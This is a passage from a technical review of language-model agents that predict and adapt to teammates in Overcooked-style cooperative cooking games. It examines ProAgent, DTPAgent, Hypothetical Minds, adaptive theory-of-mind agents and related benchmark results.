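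### From an analysis to a move

ProAgent makes its decisions in a part called the planner. There, the language model writes an analysis of the scene, then predicts the teammate's next skill, and finally names one skill for its own player. The order matters because a language model generates each piece of text from the text before it, so its choice of skill can draw on the analysis and prediction it has already written. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer.

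ProAgent predicts a single skill for the teammate, without a probability. When a soup has just started cooking and the teammate's hands are empty, the teammate might be equally likely to fetch a dish or an onion, but the model has to predict only one. Goel and colleagues represent an agent's belief with probabilities, which can express this kind of uncertainty.

Before the player moves, the scaffold checks whether the chosen skill is possible in the current state. If it is not, a component called the verificator prompts the language model to go through the skill's preconditions and identify the one that failed. The model's explanation can be wrong. In one published example, the player is holding a dish and the plan is to pick up an onion. The model's first output describes the player's hands as empty, and the model corrects this only when prompted to check again. Zhang and colleagues tried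 a procedure with two checks and a conclusion, but found that one round was usually enough.

The scaffold then adds the explanation to the original prompt and runs the planner again. The model writes a new analysis and chooses another skill, and this repeats until the skill is possible. If the prompt includes the prediction step, the model also predicts the teammate's action again each time. The check only covers whether a skill is possible, not whether it is a good idea, so a plan to put an onion on the counter passes even if the pot needs that onion.

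Once a skill passes, a controller turns it into moves. Zhang and colleagues used the path search that comes with the Overcooked software for this. In one example, a player next to the pot fills its dish in three time steps, which include turning to face the pot and interacting with it. When the skill is finished, the controller signals the planner to make its next decision.

The scaffold also stores the state description, the analysis, any prediction and the chosen skill in a memory. It adds only $K$ entries from this memory to the next prompt. These can be the most recent entries or those whose text most closely resembles the current situation. $K$ determines how much of the teammate's past behaviour the model can take into account.

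### Correcting a wrong prediction

A stored prediction can mislead the model later if the teammate did something else, so ProAgent compares each prediction with what the teammate did. Zhang and colleagues call this step belief correction. The scaffold has to recognize which skill the teammate used from its results, such as an onion appearing in the teammate's hands.

The preprint describes two ways to correct the record. One replaces the wrong prediction with the teammate's actual behaviour, and the other keeps the prediction but marks it as wrong. Zhang and colleagues' version in the AAAI proceedings renames the step belief revision and keeps both the predictions and the actual behaviour. Suppose the model predicted that the teammate would pick up a dish, but the teammate picked up an onion. The next prompt could contain any of the following records.

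| Treatment of the prediction | Record in the next prompt |
|---|---|
| No correction | The teammate will pick up a dish |
| Replacement | The teammate picked up an onion |
| Annotation | The teammate will pick up a dish (wrong) |
| Both kept | Predicted: pick up a dish. Actual: pick up an onion |

Replacement gives the model an accurate history of the teammate but does not show that the model's prediction was wrong. After several replacements, the record might show the teammate repeatedly picking up onions, and the model could infer that this teammate prefers to load the pot. Annotation lets the model consider why its prediction failed and avoid repeating the error. But annotation alone does not state what the teammate did instead, so the model has to work this out from the current scene. Using both provides all this information but makes the prompt longer.

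These corrections don't change the language model. They affect its decisions only while they remain in the prompt, so if the scaffold retrieves only the latest entry, each correction influences just one decision.

### Two decisions in one kitchen

Zhang and colleagues illustrate belief revision with the same mistake, in which the model predicts that its teammate will pick up a dish but the teammate picks up an onion. The example below places this mistake in Cramped Room, at a moment when it wastes time. The kitchen's state and the model's replies are invented.

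A pot of three onions has just started to cook, and both players have empty hands. One of them should get a dish within the next 20 steps, while the other could get an onion for the next soup. The model predicts that the teammate will pick up a dish, so it plans to pick up an onion. The agent can do this because its hands are empty, and the controller moves it to the onion dispenser. By the time the agent has its onion, the teammate is also holding an onion instead of the predicted dish.

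For the second decision, the scaffold describes the new state, in which each player holds an onion and the pot is full and cooking. It also corrects the earlier prediction in the prompt to record that the teammate picked up an onion. The model infers that the teammate is working on the next soup and has left the dish to the agent. It predicts that the teammate will put its onion in the pot when there is room, and it plans to pick up a dish.

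The scaffold rejects this plan because the agent's hands are full. The model identifies the failed condition, plans again and chooses to put the onion on the counter. This is possible, so the controller carries it out. The agent can get the dish on its next trip, probably before the soup is ready. Because of the wrong prediction, the agent lost the time it took to fetch the onion and put it down.

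Without the correction, the prompt would still record that the teammate was going for a dish. The model might then keep its onion and leave the dish to a teammate that isn't going to fetch one. But the description of the current state would show an onion in the teammate's hands, so a capable model might detect the contradiction anyway. The value of belief correction therefore depends on how often the current scene already reveals the mistake. Zhang and colleagues did not report a test with prediction on and correction off.

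### What the parts contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in Cramped Room with three kinds of prompt. The table shows the score for each and the equivalent number of soups.

| What the model writes before its plan | Score | Soups |
|---|---:|---:|
| An analysis and a prediction | 204 | 10.2 |
| An analysis only | 184 | 9.2 |
| Neither | 100 | 5.0 |

The analysis, in which the model describes the situation before it acts, accounts for 84 of the 104 points gained, and it would also help an agent working alone. Predicting the teammate's behavior adds the other 20 points, or one extra soup per episode.

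The 20-point gap is also less certain than the 84-point gap. The researchers give one average per prompt and don't report how much the scores varied. When *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* later tested ProAgent in the same kitchen with a range of trained teammates, the standard deviation was 26 points in one starting position and 18 in the other. If the scores in the table are averages over five episodes, the fewest that would make each total a whole number of soups, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 points but could not produce one of 84.

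Even if the gain from prediction is real, it might not come from understanding the teammate, because adding a prediction also makes the model write more before it chooses a plan. A useful control would have the model write something else of similar length, or give it a deliberately wrong prediction. Cramped Room is also a poor test of the effect, because one player can do most of the work there. Prediction might help more on a layout where the players depend on each other, or less if the teammate follows a convention that the model cannot predict.

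An analysis can contain a prediction even when the prompt has no separate field for it. In the published demonstrations, the analysis often mentions what the teammate should do next. The 184-point condition may therefore include some informal reasoning about the teammate. If so, the 20 points measure only the benefit of stating the prediction as a skill.

Zhang and colleagues used the analysis-only prompt in their main experiments, where ProAgent outscored most of the trained agents, and they retrieved only the latest memory entry. According to their code notes, they used the same prompt with $K$ set to 0 or 1, so in some runs the model may have had no record of earlier decisions. The model made no explicit predictions, so belief correction had nothing to correct. With at most one earlier entry, the model also could not have learned a particular teammate's habits over an episode. The results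 are therefore much stronger evidence about a language model that analyses the current scene well than about one that learns to anticipate its teammate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ProAgent without the verificator, and its success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. They do not define success precisely or give the rate with the verificator in place, but the figure probably means that GPT-3.5 often chose skills the player could not carry out. It cannot be compared directly with the 204, 184 and 100 points, which measure soup. The result shows that GPT-3.5 needed a program to catch its mistakes, even with the conditions for every skill written in the prompt.

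### What people built in by hand

ProAgent needs no training on the task, but its developers supplied much of what a trained agent has to discover. A reinforcement learning agent starts with six basic actions and has to learn that carrying an onion to a pot is useful. ProAgent starts with a list of skills that covers every stage of making soup, with the conditions for using them and examples of good decisions. People also wrote the program that turns the game's state into text, the check for impossible skills and the path search. For a new task, developers would have to rewrite most of these.

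The list of skills also limits what ProAgent can predict. A teammate might intend to block a corridor, wait for a handover or use only the left-hand pot, but every prediction must be one of six skills.

Newer models may need less of this help. *DuoCook* cut its instructions from about 3,600 words to about 440, removing the descriptions of the kitchen stations, the strategy advice and the information about the teammate. It kept the recipes, the names of the operations and the images of the kitchen. Three of the five models scored within two points of their earlier results. GPT-6 Astra went from 31 completed orders to 21, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 10 to 3, although neither drop in score was statistically significant. All the models still received feedback when an action failed, so the test does not show whether they could manage without something like ProAgent's verificator.

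Later systems have kept much of ProAgent's structure. The standard agent in *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) also has a planner, a memory and a loop that handles impossible actions, but the loop has a maximum number of attempts, and the agents can talk to each other. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning with Adaptive Skill Synthesis* (2025) notes that language-model planners in multi-agent games often rely on a ready-made controller for individual moves.

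*CollabBench* uses almost the same skills as ProAgent, plus one for sending messages. Its prompt for a model that grades the play includes a rule against picking up a dish before the soup is ready, which is stricter than ProAgent's rule. An agent that followed the stricter rule would fetch the dish too late and leave the finished soup in the pot. A hand-written rule can therefore prevent an agent from acting on a correct prediction.

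### How much the controller explains

Some of ProAgent's apparent adaptability comes from its controller, which routes the agent around a blocking teammate without using the language model. Zhang and colleagues added this rerouting to the standard path search.

Rerouting deals with the collisions that trouble self-play agents in Coordination Ring. ProAgent's controller has no preferred direction, so it can take whichever route is free without knowing the teammate's convention. Zhang and colleagues give a teammate that prefers to go anticlockwise as an example of what the controller can handle.

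The controller also moves at random when the planner has no clear goal. The prompt lists waiting as a skill but forbids it elsewhere. According to the preprint, the controller responds to an instruction to wait by moving at random, which can stop the agent from blocking the pots. Zhang and colleagues add that random movement helps to break deadlocks caused by the conventions of trained teammates. For example, if two players stand face to face in a narrow passage and both keep trying to move forward, a random step by either can free both. Carroll and colleagues had used a similar trick to free their human proxies when the proxies got stuck.

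Zhang and colleagues did not test ProAgent without rerouting or random movement, so exactly how many points these features add is unknown. In their planner experiment, all three prompts used a controller, yet the score without analysis or prediction was only 100. Good path-finding was therefore not enough to reach 204 in Cramped Room, and the model's choice of skills made a large difference. The experiment does not show what the best prompt would have scored without the controller's help.

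ProAgent outscored the trained agents even in the Asymmetric Advantages layout, where the players work in separate areas and cannot block each other, so stepping around a teammate cannot explain its lead there. Short, reliable routes might explain part of it, because a trained agent has to choose every move itself and can get stuck in a situation it has not met before. Rerouting around a teammate could explain much more of the lead in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where the passages are narrow.

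A fairer comparison would give the same controller to an agent that chooses skills by simple rules. If that agent did nearly as well with unfamiliar teammates, the language model would explain little of ProAgent's performance. The Overcooked software already includes a rule-based player called Greedy. Zhang and colleagues mention it in their code notes as a teammate for testing other language models, including an early version of GPT-4, but they did not include it among the five methods they compared with ProAgent.

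The controller helps less when a convention concerns where to leave items. In Forced Coordination, the players pass onions and dishes across three counter squares. Zhang and colleagues found that a pair of fictitious co-play agents always exchanged onions on the first square and dishes on the third, while a pair of maximum-entropy agents used the first square for everything. When ProAgent supplied ingredients for a fictitious co-play agent to cook, that agent inexplicably failed to put onions in the pot.

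Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the trained agents' conventions, but ProAgent's design also makes these conventions hard to follow. Its skill for putting an item on the counter does not specify a square, and ProAgent prompts the model to ignore locations. The model could correctly predict that its teammate needs an onion but be unable to choose the square where the teammate would pick it up.

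## Other ways for a language model to predict a teammate

ProAgent guesses the teammate's next skill once per decision, and if the guess is wrong, its scaffold corrects the record for later prompts. Other systems do more with the language model's predictions. DTPAgent simulates what would follow each of its possible moves. Hypothetical Minds keeps several explanations of the teammate's behaviour and scores them. Adaptive Theory of Mind estimates whether the teammate is trying to predict the agent.

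### Simulating the rest of the game

Jing, Li and colleagues presented DTPAgent in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* at AAMAS, a multi-agent systems conference, in May 2026. Decision-time planning means playing out possible futures before each move, as strong Go programs do. A Go program has the rules and can model its opponent as a strong player, but an agent with an unfamiliar teammate has no such model, so DTPAgent gets one from a language model.

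It uses two instances of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One receives the current state and examples of what the teammate did in earlier states, and predicts the teammate's next action. The other receives the state, both players' actions and examples of earlier steps, and predicts the next state and the reward. Neither is trained on the task. Their examples come from a store that starts empty and gains one entry after each step of actual play. In the published algorithm, the store carries over from one episode to the next, so only the first episode is strictly a first meeting.

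To value an action $a$ in state $s_t$, DTPAgent imagines taking it and uses the two models to predict what the teammate does and what happens next. It then picks its own next action at random, predicts again, and continues to the end of the episode. It does this $M$ times for each action and keeps the best result:

$$Q(s_t, a) = \max_{m \in \{1, \dots, M\}} \; \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \hat{r}_{m,k}$$

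Here $\hat{r}_{m,k}$ is the predicted reward at step $k$ of simulation $m$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

Keeping the best of $M$ simulations makes the estimate optimistic. Suppose one action earns 20 points in every simulation, while another has a 10% chance of earning 40 points and otherwise earns nothing. With $M = 10$, at least one simulation of the second action has a 65% chance of reaching 40, so the agent will usually choose that action, even though it earns only 4 points on average.

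This isn't always a mistake. If the 40 points came from a good sequence of the agent's own random moves, the agent can try to repeat those moves. But if the points depended on an unlikely action by the teammate, or on a soup that the model wrongly predicted, the agent can't make that happen. Jing and colleagues argue that the estimate becomes more accurate as $M$ increases, which is true for the agent's own choices. But more simulations also make a fluke more likely. In the example, raising $M$ to 20 increases the chance of overvaluing the second action to 88%.

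### How accurate the simulations are

Jing and colleagues checked the predictions against what human proxies did next. They also tried replacing the teammate model with random guessing, and with copying the teammate's action from the most similar stored example. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Layout | Random guess | Most similar example | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
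| Cramped Room | 16.9 | 20.5 | 53.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 16.4 | 17.9 | 62.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 17.0 | 21.7 | 49.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 17.8 | 23.8 | 51.5 |
| Counter Circuit | 16.3 | 13.5 | 59.3 |

The language model did far better than either substitute, so it must be doing more than copying the closest example. But random guessing is a weak baseline. Strouse and colleagues found that people stand still for much of this game, and a proxy that imitates them may do the same. Always predicting the teammate's most common action might therefore score well above 17%, but Jing and colleagues did not test this.

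Errors also build up over a simulation. If each prediction has a 55% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the next five are all right is about 5%. Some of these errors are harmless, since a teammate that takes a different route to the same pot still delivers its onion. But the later steps of a long simulation are probably closer to what a plausible cook might do than to what this teammate will do.

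The predictions about the kitchen were better. Jing and colleagues measured how far each predicted state and reward differed from the real one, with 0 for a perfect match. The language model's average error was 0.19 to 0.43, depending on the layout, compared with 0.98 to 2.65 for copying the most similar example. The teammate therefore seems harder to predict than the kitchen. When the researchers replaced either model with random guesses, returns with the human proxies also dropped considerably.

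They then tested $M$ at 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Returns with human proxies showed an "overall upward trend", though they may not have risen with every increase in $M$ on every layout. Some of this gain is expected because random moves seldom make a soup, so the agent needs many attempts to find a useful sequence. Replacing Qwen with any of four other models of similar size made little difference. In Cramped Room, for example, average returns stayed between 150 and 172.

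The drawback is the number of model calls. With six possible actions and the default $M = 10$, every simulated time step takes 120 calls, two for each of 60 simulations. If the algorithm ran exactly as written from the start of a standard 400-step episode, its first decision would take 48,000 calls. Jing and colleagues do not report how many calls their experiments used, but they acknowledge that the method needs a lot of computation and suggest stopping unpromising simulations early.

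Similar simulations can help in conversation, where each party makes far fewer moves. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* describes an agent for repeated negotiations. The agent models the other party from past talks and simulates that party's response to each of several possible moves.

### Competing explanations in words

DTPAgent's examples record what a teammate did but not why. Hypothetical Minds (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a system built on GPT-4, generates hypotheses to explain the teammate's behaviour. One hypothesis might be that the teammate only handles tomatoes and leaves the dishes to others. The system keeps the hypotheses that predict well.

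In its cooking game, the system updates its hypotheses each time a player delivers a dish:

1. Ordinary code labels what the teammate has done, such as picking up a tomato.
2. A language model compares these labels with the earlier predictions and marks each prediction true or false.
3. If no hypothesis has predicted well enough, the model writes a new one. It sees the history and the best earlier hypotheses, so it can refine one of them.
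4. The model predicts the teammate's next behaviour from the new hypothesis and from each of the five best earlier ones.
5. The model chooses a strategy to suit the most trusted hypothesis, then breaks it into steps for a path-finding program to carry out.

Each hypothesis has a value $V$, which changes after every check:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.3. A hypothesis with a value of at least 0.7 counts as validated. The agent then plans with it and stops generating alternatives. If no hypothesis has reached 0.7, the agent uses the newest one.

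A hypothesis that starts at 0 rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 with successive correct predictions, so it takes four in a row to reach the validation threshold of 0.7. A wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23. A single error always ends validation, because even a value close to 1 would fall to about 0.4. Over a long run, a hypothesis that is right a fraction $p$ of the time has an average value of $2p - 1$, which reaches 0.7 when $p$ is 85%.

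Vague predictions can meet this demanding standard. A prediction that the teammate will "help with the cooking" would seldom be wrong, but it would give the agent little to plan around. In the kitchen, checks happen only after deliveries, so the agent needs at least four deliveries to validate anything. A pair that works together badly makes few deliveries and therefore gets little evidence about what is going wrong.

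### What the hypotheses add

Cross and colleagues tested the system in a tomato-soup version of the Asymmetric Advantages layout. They paired it with a skilled trained agent, an earlier and less capable checkpoint, and a player that never moved. PlanReAct is a similar language-model agent that plans without forming hypotheses about its teammate. Reflexion doesn't form them either, but it reviews its own failed plans. The table gives the average reward over five episodes, with the standard error.

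| Teammate | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled | 628 ± 35 | 403 ± 70 | 293 ± 38 |
| Less skilled | 499 ± 78 | 456 ± 56 | 403 ± 65 |
| Never moves | 427 ± 43 | 293 ± 37 | 398 ± 34 |

With the skilled teammate, Hypothetical Minds outperforms the other methods by a wide margin. This fits the idea that predicting a teammate helps when the teammate can contribute. The differences between methods are small compared with the errors when the teammate is less skilled.

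Self-review may also contribute to Hypothetical Minds' lead over PlanReAct. For the cooking game, Cross and colleagues gave Hypothetical Minds the same kind of self-review as Reflexion, to stop it repeating impossible actions. This probably explains much of its lead with the motionless teammate, where there is almost nothing to predict and Reflexion does nearly as well. Self-review alone cannot explain the result with the skilled teammate, because Reflexion came last of the three there.

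The researchers tested the system's parts separately only in a competitive game based on rock-paper-scissors. Scoring the hypotheses improved results; without it, GPT-4 found the right explanation only some of the time. Refining old hypotheses helped most against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous choice. Keeping at least one old hypothesis made the biggest difference, and keeping more than three added little.

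An outside test in August 2026 was less favourable. Goel and colleagues adapted Hypothetical Minds and ProAgent to Burrito, a more complicated cooking game, and gave both agents the same skills and controller. The 12 unfamiliar teammates were trained agents with different preferences, such as washing plates or chopping ingredients. Hypothetical Minds averaged 284 points in a ring-shaped kitchen and 486 in an open one, while ProAgent averaged 248 and 556. Both scored close to zero in a kitchen that forces the players to cooperate. Given how much the scores varied, the two agents performed about equally, so keeping several scored explanations had no clear advantage over ProAgent's single guess.

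*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a stricter way to score explanations. Its system, ROTE, has a language model write each hypothesis as a Python program that names one action for every situation. If $\lambda$ is a program and the other agent took actions $a_i$ after observations $o_i$, the program's probability is

$$p(\lambda \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

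The action a program predicts gets probability $1 - \epsilon$, and the other actions share $\epsilon$ equally. With six actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a correct prediction multiplies the program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. Each program must predict a specific action, so it cannot score well by being vague, and the system can check its prediction at every step without asking a language model to judge.

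### Matching the teammate's depth of reasoning

A sensible prediction can still cause trouble if the teammate predicts the agent's behavior in the same way. Suppose two cooks meet in a corridor one square wide, and one has to back out to let the other through. If each predicts that the other will keep walking, both back out. Both then wait outside, because each still expects the other to walk in.

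*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to the depth, or order, of each agent's reasoning. An order-0 agent chooses an action from the current state and treats its teammate as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes that its teammate is order 0, predicts the teammate's action and chooses an action that fits. An order-2 agent assumes that its teammate is order 1.

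In the corridor, an order-0 cook keeps walking, an order-1 cook backs out, and an order-2 cook keeps walking because it expects the other to back out. Two order-1 cooks fail because both back out, and an order-0 cook and an order-2 cook fail because they walk into each other. A pair works well when one member reasons exactly one level deeper than the other, so deeper reasoning is no better in itself.

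Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent estimates the teammate's order during the game. At each step, the language model predicts what a teammate of order 0, 1 or 2 would do. The agent acts on one of these predictions and then sees what the teammate did. Each order $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which starts at 1 and changes under a rule called Hedge:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_k}, \qquad P_k = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}$$

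The loss $\ell_k$ is 1 if order $k$'s prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and $\eta$ is 1. The agent picks an order at random with probabilities $P_k$. If only the order-0 prediction is right at every step, $P_0$ rises from 33% to 58% after one step and to 91% after three. A simpler rule, Follow-the-Leader, always uses the order with the fewest errors so far.

The agent can learn about the teammate's order only when the three predictions differ. In one cooking game with Hedge, this first happened at step 5, when both players approached the pot. An order-0 teammate tried to enter the same square as the agent, while an order-1 teammate stayed where it was. The agent adjusted its weights. On the next step, it gave way to the order-0 teammate but went ahead when paired with the order-1 teammate.

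### Results with matched and mismatched teammates

The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B in four tests and ran each pairing 30 times. In the first, two players repeatedly choose between two options and earn points only if they choose differently, up to a total of 75. In the next two, the players have to pass each other on a small grid within 30 steps. The last is a symmetrical version of Cramped Room with a 100-step limit. The table gives points for the first test and average completion time for the others, where lower is better. If the two agents have different orders, the lower-order agent is the first player.

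| Pair | Two options | Wider grid | Narrower grid | Cooking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orders 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Orders 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| Orders 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| Orders 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| Orders 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| Orders 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| Two adaptive agents, Follow-the-Leader | 0 | 20.9 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
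| Two adaptive agents, Hedge | 68 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

The mismatched pairs mostly ran out of time, even though both players used the same capable language model. In the two-option game, after two order-1 agents chose the same option, each expected the other to switch, so both repeated their choice for all 15 rounds. With a teammate of any fixed order, the adaptive agent performed almost as well as an agent of the right order for that teammate.

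Two adaptive agents using Follow-the-Leader had a problem similar to that of the two cooks in the corridor. They adjusted to each other in the same way at the same time, so they stayed mismatched. Hedge mostly avoids this because it chooses randomly, so the two agents are likely to eventually choose different orders.

Mu and colleagues also paired the adaptive agent with Greedy, the planning program that comes with Overcooked, and with an agent trained in a population. The adaptive agent classified both mostly as order 0. With Hedge, the average weights for orders 0, 1 and 2 were 0.75, 0.08 and 0.18 for Greedy, and 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36 for the trained agent. The researchers conclude that neither genuinely models its teammate. The weight on order 2 is weak evidence against this, since order-0 and order-2 agents often make the same move, as they do in the corridor.

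But the weights only show which of three predictions fits best. A trained agent that learned to follow its teammate's direction of travel, without reasoning about what the teammate expects, might also look like order 0. If most trained teammates look like order 0, an agent that always reasons at order 1, as ProAgent roughly does when predicting its teammate, will usually match them without estimating their order. The adaptive method should help more with people or other language models, whose depth of reasoning may vary.

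The order also matters less when several responses would work. The researchers added a third option to their game, so that two of the three options fitted whatever the teammate chose. They also made the model's replies more random. With both changes, mismatched pairs averaged 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74. A kitchen with wide passages and several useful jobs is probably more like this game than the narrow corridor.

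### Cost and changing teammates

The table compares what information each system needs about its teammate, how many model calls it makes and what happens when the teammate's behaviour changes. The number of calls for Adaptive Theory of Mind comes from counting the steps in its method.

| | DTPAgent | Hypothetical Minds | Adaptive Theory of Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Examples of the teammate's actions in many states | Four correct predictions in a row to validate an explanation | A few moments when the three orders predict different actions |
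| Model calls | 120 per simulated step | Eight per update, or two after validation | Six or seven per decision |
| After a change | Old examples stay in the store | One wrong prediction ends validation | Old errors keep their full weight |

With GPT-4, Hypothetical Minds cost about $10 and took 45 minutes to play a 1,000-step episode of the rock-paper-scissors game, compared with $4 and 21 minutes for PlanReAct. Hypothetical Minds becomes cheaper once it finds a good hypothesis. Its most expensive episodes tended to have lower scores, mainly because it had to keep generating hypotheses when none predicted well.

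Another way to reduce computation is to have the language model write its reasoning as rules in advance. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, the model writes one decision tree that predicts the teammate's behaviour and another that uses the prediction to choose the agent's action. An ordinary program can follow these trees quickly, but they can only respond to differences between teammates that the model included.

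Hypothetical Minds has the best evidence of coping when another agent changes strategy, although it comes from the competitive game. The system averaged 48.5 points against opponents that changed strategy after the first round, and between 50 and 64 against those that always made the same choice. But the opponents changed before the agent could have validated a hypothesis, so it had little to unlearn.

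The adaptive agent could react much more slowly to a late change in its teammate's behavior. If a teammate acts like order 0 for 20 informative steps and then like order 1, the order-0 prediction has to fail 20 times before the two orders have equal weight again, under either weighting rule. ROTE's formula has the same weakness because it multiplies probabilities over the whole history. DTPAgent may do better if it happens to retrieve recent examples, but Jing and colleagues did not test it with a teammate that changes during a game.

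Fixed-share methods are a known remedy for this delay. They return a small part of the total weight to every option at each step, so an option that has been wrong for a long time can recover quickly. TALENTS, the trained agent from Goel and colleagues' *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, uses one to update its estimate of the teammate's strategy. Adaptive Theory of Mind could do the same with its three orders of reasoning.

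## Acting on a correct prediction in time

An agent can predict its teammate correctly and still do the wrong thing. It may choose an action that doesn't fit its prediction, or it may choose a suitable action but continue with it after the teammate has changed plans. A more accurate prediction would fix neither problem. The first can be seen even in simple games where players choose again each round, but the second arises only in tasks such as cooking, where a skill takes many steps.

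### Literal and functional theory of mind

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another player's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that player. It argues that most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure only the literal kind, because the model answers questions about a situation without having to act in it.

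They measure prediction by the percentage of correct guesses. They measure adaptation by regret, which is how much less the model earned than the best possible player would have earned with the same partner or opponent. If $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is the best player's, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^* - r_t\right)$$

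Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1. A player that always counters the move wins every round, while one that chooses at random averages zero. The random player's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score, is therefore 1 point per round. The table also gives the regret each model would have had by always playing the best response to its own predictions.

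| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

LLAMA-2 predicted its opponent's next move correctly almost every time but played about as well as if it had chosen its own moves at random. Mixtral had its own predictions in the prompt, 92% of them correct, and still had a regret of 0.64 per round. When the researchers gave a later model, LLAMA-3 70B, the opponent's actual next move, its regret was still 0.24, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed earning as much as possible.

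The same thing happened in a cooperative game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Mixtral predicted 97.3% of its partner's choices. It would have lost 0.22 points per round if it had followed those predictions, but it lost 2.06.

The distilled DeepSeek model, by contrast, played almost perfectly while predicting badly. The researchers asked for predictions separately from moves, so its answers may not reflect the reasoning behind its moves. It also played less reliably against opponents that react to its moves. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.91 per round against a tit-for-tat-style opponent.

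### What newer models find difficult

The models in those tests are all several generations old, and newer ones adapt much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at order 0, 1 or 2. It earned more than human players against all three and, unlike the humans, did better when its opponent reasoned at a higher order. The humans had only three seconds for each choice, which probably widened the gap.

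The researchers also used an inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to check. Asking models to predict the employer's choice before making their own raised the payoff of all three models that tried it. GPT-4.1's average rose from 0.37 to 0.56 per round, about the human level. DeepSeek's rose from 0.36 to 0.50, even though its predictions were no better than chance. DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds without the request and in 39.6% with it. The request may have helped mainly by breaking a rigid habit that the employer could exploit.

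GPT-5.4 seems to have more trouble working out what the other player expects than acting on that information. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested it on recorded rounds of a two-choice hide-and-seek game. Using its own estimate of the opponent's expectation, it chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. This rose to 96.3% when it was given the true value. In a separate test, its own estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

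Some open-weight models fail to use information they encode about an opponent's strategy. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read that strategy from the internal activity of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In about 95% of repeated two-choice games, a best response to the decoded strategy would have earned a higher payoff than the model did. Adding the decoded strategy to the prompt changed the models' choices but did not reliably improve their payoffs.

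There is less evidence from cooperative tasks. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites a result from EnactToM, a benchmark in which agents cooperate in a simulated physical setting. Frontier models could report their partners' beliefs but scored 0% on the benchmark's hard tests of acting on those beliefs. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a similar failure in a treasure-hunting game, where a vision-language model's stated belief did not lead it to move in the right direction.

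van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, list three possible reasons for such failures. The model may lack the ability altogether, it may have the ability but use it only when prompted, or it may represent the other player's beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. They suggest altering those representations while an agent plays a game such as Hanabi and checking whether its moves change. Sobotka and colleagues did something close to this in their two-choice games. Altering the represented strategy moved the model's choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. The connection therefore exists but is weak, at least in those models.

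### How BayesBeliefAgent decides when to replan

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma detected changes in their opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjusted. This was easy because each round required a new decision. A cook halfway to the chopping board, however, has already committed to a plan, and ProAgent's scaffold normally requests a new plan only when the current skill ends or becomes impossible.

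BayesBeliefAgent, which Goel and colleagues introduced in August 2026, can interrupt a skill before it ends. A language model, mainly GPT-4o, chooses the skills. Ordinary code tracks the teammate and controls when the language model makes a new plan.

The tracker starts with a probability for each skill $\psi$ based on what the teammate has done so far in the episode. If $C(\psi)$ is the number of times the teammate appears to have completed that skill, the starting belief is

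$$b_0(\psi) = \frac{C(\psi) + 1}{\sum_{\varphi \in \Psi}\left(C(\varphi) + 1\right)}$$

The added 1 keeps any skill from starting at zero. The tracker then watches the teammate's moves $a'_1, \dots, a'_t$ and applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(\psi) \;\propto\; b_0(\psi)\prod_{l=1}^{t} p(a'_l \mid \psi)$$

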